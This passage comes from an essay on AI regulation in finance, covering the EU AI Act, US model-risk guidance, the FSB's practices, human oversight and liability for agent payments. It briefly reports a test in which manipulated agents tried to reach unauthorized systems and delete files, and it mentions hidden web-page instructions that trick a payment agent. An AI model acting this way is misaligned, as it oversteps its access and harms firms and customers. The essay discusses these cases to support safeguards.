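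The Act's list of high-risk uses apparently doesn't cover the pneumonia claim. The entry on insurance covers assessing and pricing a customer's risk, so a private insurer could use AI to deny the patient's claim without taking on the high-risk duties. A public health service that used AI to decide whether she was eligible for care would have to comply with them. Trading isn't on the list either. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, such as sorting files, unless they profile people.

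The EU's older data protection law covers part of this gap. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself count as such a decision if lenders drew heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates.

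The Act's other set of rules applies to general-purpose models, however customers use them. Developers must document these models and give information to the firms that build on them. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized this kind of computing threshold. It is easier to defend as a trigger for testing than as a measure of danger, because a developer knows how much computing power it used long before anyone knows how customers will use the model.

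The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The duties for the listed uses were due to take effect a year later, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, the Act regulates the makers of the most capable models more closely than the banks and employers that use AI to make decisions about people.

### Model risk at American banks

US bank supervisors were asking banks to manage the risks of their models long before language models existed. Their best-known guidance, SR 11-7, dates from April 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains.

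Under the new guidance, risk depends on both the model and how the bank uses it. A model's *inherent risk* comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. Its *materiality* depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. Even an accurate model can be high-risk if the bank misuses it. For example, a model that accurately predicts whether credit card customers will miss a payment this year may be useless for 30-year mortgages.

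Banks keep an *inventory* of their models, with enough information about each to understand its risks. Without one, a bank that discovers a fault in a supplier's data can't easily find every decision that relied on that data. Banks also *validate* each model, generally before first using it. Validators examine whether the design makes sense, compare predictions with outcomes, and keep checking as customers and markets change.

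Suppose that a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 420 do instead of 300. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be:

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

The gap of 120 would then be about seven standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Defaults aren't independent in a recession, so the validators would still have to find out whether the model was wrong or the economy had changed. They would also learn nothing about the applicants the bank refused.

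Finally, the guidance calls for *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives an example in the June draft of its practices for financial firms. A large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing method. Tests showed that it didn't do so consistently and that its training data differed from the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed deploying it. A reviewer who checks one decision at a time would have been unlikely to find either problem.

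A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads their bank statements. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably wouldn't cover a formula like Robodebt's averaging. Anthropic's usage policy has a similar exclusion.

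Even where the guidance applies, it is only advice. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. One opinion article in American Banker complains that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Another argues that the technology is changing too quickly for a fixed framework and that banks shouldn't treat the lack of guidance as permission to do nothing. Both have a point, but the exclusion awkwardly leaves the newest systems with the least specific guidance. In April the OCC said that it and the other two agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The law firm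 Davis Polk expects later guidance to include principles for AI.

### The FSB's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final report on responsible AI adoption on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four of the report's twelve voluntary practices concern how a firm governs AI overall, and eight concern how it manages each use, including risk assessment, data, human oversight and outside suppliers. Large firms and those that use AI in critical functions may need stricter safeguards than small firms with low-risk uses. When the draft came out, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicted that the practices would influence supervisors even though they aren't binding.

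The FSB's practices cover several uses that the other rules miss:

| Use | EU list of high-risk uses | US model-risk guidance | FSB practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank scores loan applicants with conventional machine learning | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A bank scores them with a language model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A private insurer uses AI to deny a health claim | Apparently not covered | Not covered | Covered |
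| A fund lets an agent trade its own money | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A government agency calculates debts with a fixed formula | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The rules with the broadest coverage are therefore not binding. Other laws, including those on discrimination, insurance and markets, still apply in every row of the table.

The June draft also separates materiality from risk. A use is *material* if it matters to the firm's survival, critical operations or legal duties, and *risky* if it could cause harm. An agent that tidies up old files may be unimportant to the business but dangerous because it can reach customer records. A firm using the grid of influence and consequence described earlier could miss the danger because the agent's task looks trivial.

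A case study in the final report shows why access matters. During testing at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT's account doesn't include the model, the number of attempts or whether any succeeded, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen. It does show the value of hostile testing before release, since a test of the agents' ordinary work might have found nothing wrong.

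A better model might resist more of these manipulations, but the insurer could also remove the agents' power to delete files. The June draft recommends this principle of least privilege for agents and any agents they create. It also describes banks whose inventories list the tools each agent can use. Some certify an agent for use only within set boundaries, so that another department can't quietly use it for a different purpose.

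DIGIT reports that the final version adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The final version also lists the loss of staff skills as a risk, which the June draft's chapter on risks did not mention. A bank that plans to return to manual work if its supplier fails needs staff who still know how to do it.

### What people can realistically oversee

The FSB wants human oversight to match a system's risk, complexity and autonomy. The June draft describes six forms, which a firm can combine:

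| Form | What people do | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Routine customer questions |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | Firms with many AI systems |
| Human-in-command | Set limits on what the system may do | Highly autonomous agents |
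| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Loan refusals |

"Human-in-command" has very different meanings in different frameworks, so a firm comparing them should read the definitions. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term for a person who makes each decision with some help from AI. In the FSB's draft, the person sets the boundaries and the agent makes the decisions within them. A bank could truthfully report that its loans were under human command in the FSB's sense even if no employee had looked at any of them.

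The draft acknowledges that people can't watch every decision in real time once a firm uses agents widely. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If a bank's agents completed 4,000 tasks a day, each task took 300 steps, and a person needed ten seconds to check a step, checking everything would take more than 3,300 hours a day, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts.

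The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* emphasizes that part of the FSB's answer is to have AI monitor AI, and reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea. AI monitoring is probably unavoidable, but a monitor is a poor safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The draft's preferred benchmark is a comparison model that uses different data or methods, and a bank should probably choose its monitors the same way.

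A bank also has to decide what to monitor. A record of an agent's actions is more dependable than a log of its reasoning. The draft suggests logging the reasoning, but an insurer in one of its examples worries that a language model's stated steps may not be the ones it followed. The draft also recommends watching for agents that query databases or open customer records beyond what the task needs. That warning sign appeared in all of Voroshilov's pressured runs without controls on the search.

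The draft goes further than the developers' policies on human reviewers. It rejects the assumption that involving a person ensures effective oversight, and recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating those who approve everything. An insurer's reviewer who approved 500 denials in a row would stand out under such a system, but the insurer could tell whether she had been careless only by checking her decisions on files with known errors.

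### When an agent moves money

The June draft is stricter about agents that make payments, especially with customers' money. It suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, denying agents direct access to payment systems, and recording every transaction. A limit on each payment isn't enough by itself. If an agent needs approval only above $10,000, it can make 500 payments of $9,900, totaling $4.95 million, without approval. A bank therefore also needs a limit on the total, enforced by software, as Knight Capital's losses showed.

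Under the draft, a bank remains accountable for its own agent's mistakes, even when another company built the system or a machine did the monitoring. The bank may recover some of its losses from the supplier under their contract.

Who should pay is much less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, protect consumers from unauthorized transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had her permission.

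Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her password to pay a $120 electricity bill, and it pays $1,200. If the law treats the agent like a relative who borrowed her card, she bears the loss. The analogy is imperfect because an agent isn't a legal person and she may have had no way to foresee the mistake. It is even weaker if a criminal hid instructions on a web page to trick the agent into paying him, because she gave her password only to the agent.

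If an AI agent cashes in a customer's savings certificate early, she would find it even harder to recover her loss under Regulation E. The rule treats a transfer as unauthorized only if the customer receives no benefit from it, and the money goes into her own checking account. She would probably have to pay the early-withdrawal penalty herself or seek it from the company that runs the agent.

In the EU, new product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A person hurt by a faulty medical AI system may have a claim under these rules, but someone whose AI agent sent her savings to the wrong account would have to rely on a contract or other law.

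Supervisors could tie liability for an AI agent's payment mistakes to a record of what the customer allowed, such as payments to one electricity company of up to $150 a month. The bank would pay if it let through a transfer outside those limits, and the agent's company would be liable for bad choices within them. This would work only if agents had their own logins. If banks instead paid for every mistake, agent companies would have less reason to prevent them, and banks would have a strong reason to ban agents. If customers always paid, the loss would fall on the people least able to inspect the software.

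### The case for flexible rules

The FSB's June draft offers firms a "menu" of practices rather than prescribing a single approach. JPMorganChase replied that it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB's approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, welcomed the consultation and said it appreciated the FSB's leadership.

There are good reasons to keep such practices flexible. If a rule written in 2024 had required a person to approve each output, it would have made little sense for an agent that takes 300 steps, and a small lender that uses AI to draft letters doesn't need the controls of a global bank. But words such as "appropriate" and "effective" also let firms with very different standards claim to follow the same practice. For example, one insurer might give its reviewers eight minutes per file and another thirty. Supervisors could let each insurer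 choose the time but require both to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. That requirement would still make sense if the technology changed.

The June draft also points out that not adopting AI can carry risk, because a firm without it may be less able to detect fraud. *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, makes the same point. One bank described in the June draft monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, more than any staff could read. The argument is weaker for decisions such as denying a health claim, because doctors can make them without AI and a mistake may deprive a patient of care.

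Better Markets calls the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification matters because a bank could follow all twelve of the FSB's practices and still not know whether its competitors' models make the same mistakes as its own. Orrick (2026) also notes that the FSB didn't develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help. For example, better oversight of a bank's loan model won't stop a criminal from using a different model to attack the bank.

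### Whether the rules reduce harm

Nobody has shown that any of these rules makes harmful decisions less common. The EU's duties for high-risk uses haven't begun to apply, and the FSB's final practices are less than two months old. Banks have managed model risk under SR 11-7 for 15 years, but the large banks all had the same guidance, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. The postponed trading model suggests that validation can stop a bad system, but one bank's experience isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

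The FSB's June draft supports its practices with case studies that firms chose to share. In the most encouraging one, a bank's agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier. But criminals may have changed their methods, and the bank may have made other improvements. Even if the agent caused the whole fall, the figure wouldn't show how much the analysts' approval contributed.

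Another bank used machine learning to spot small businesses in financial trouble. It identified over 95% of bad loans at least three months before they went bad, and more than 80% of the borrowers it flagged avoided default. However, the draft doesn't report how many healthy businesses the bank flagged. If it flagged 1,000 businesses and only 200 of them would have defaulted, 80% would have avoided default without any help.

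A binding rule already required brokers to control the risks of their trading systems when Knight Capital lost its money. The loss shows that a rule can fail when a firm doesn't follow it, but this rule may still have prevented accidents at other brokers, which would have left no record.

Researchers could learn more by comparing wrong refusals at US banks just above and just below the $30 billion asset threshold, although smaller banks may follow the guidance too and a voluntary rule may change little. The EU's delay offers a better opportunity. Supervisors could have independent experts review a random sample of loan refusals and benefit decisions before December 2027, then repeat the review afterwards to see whether the error rate fell more for the listed uses than for similar decisions outside the list. They would have to draw the first sample soon, before firms change their workflows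 to comply.
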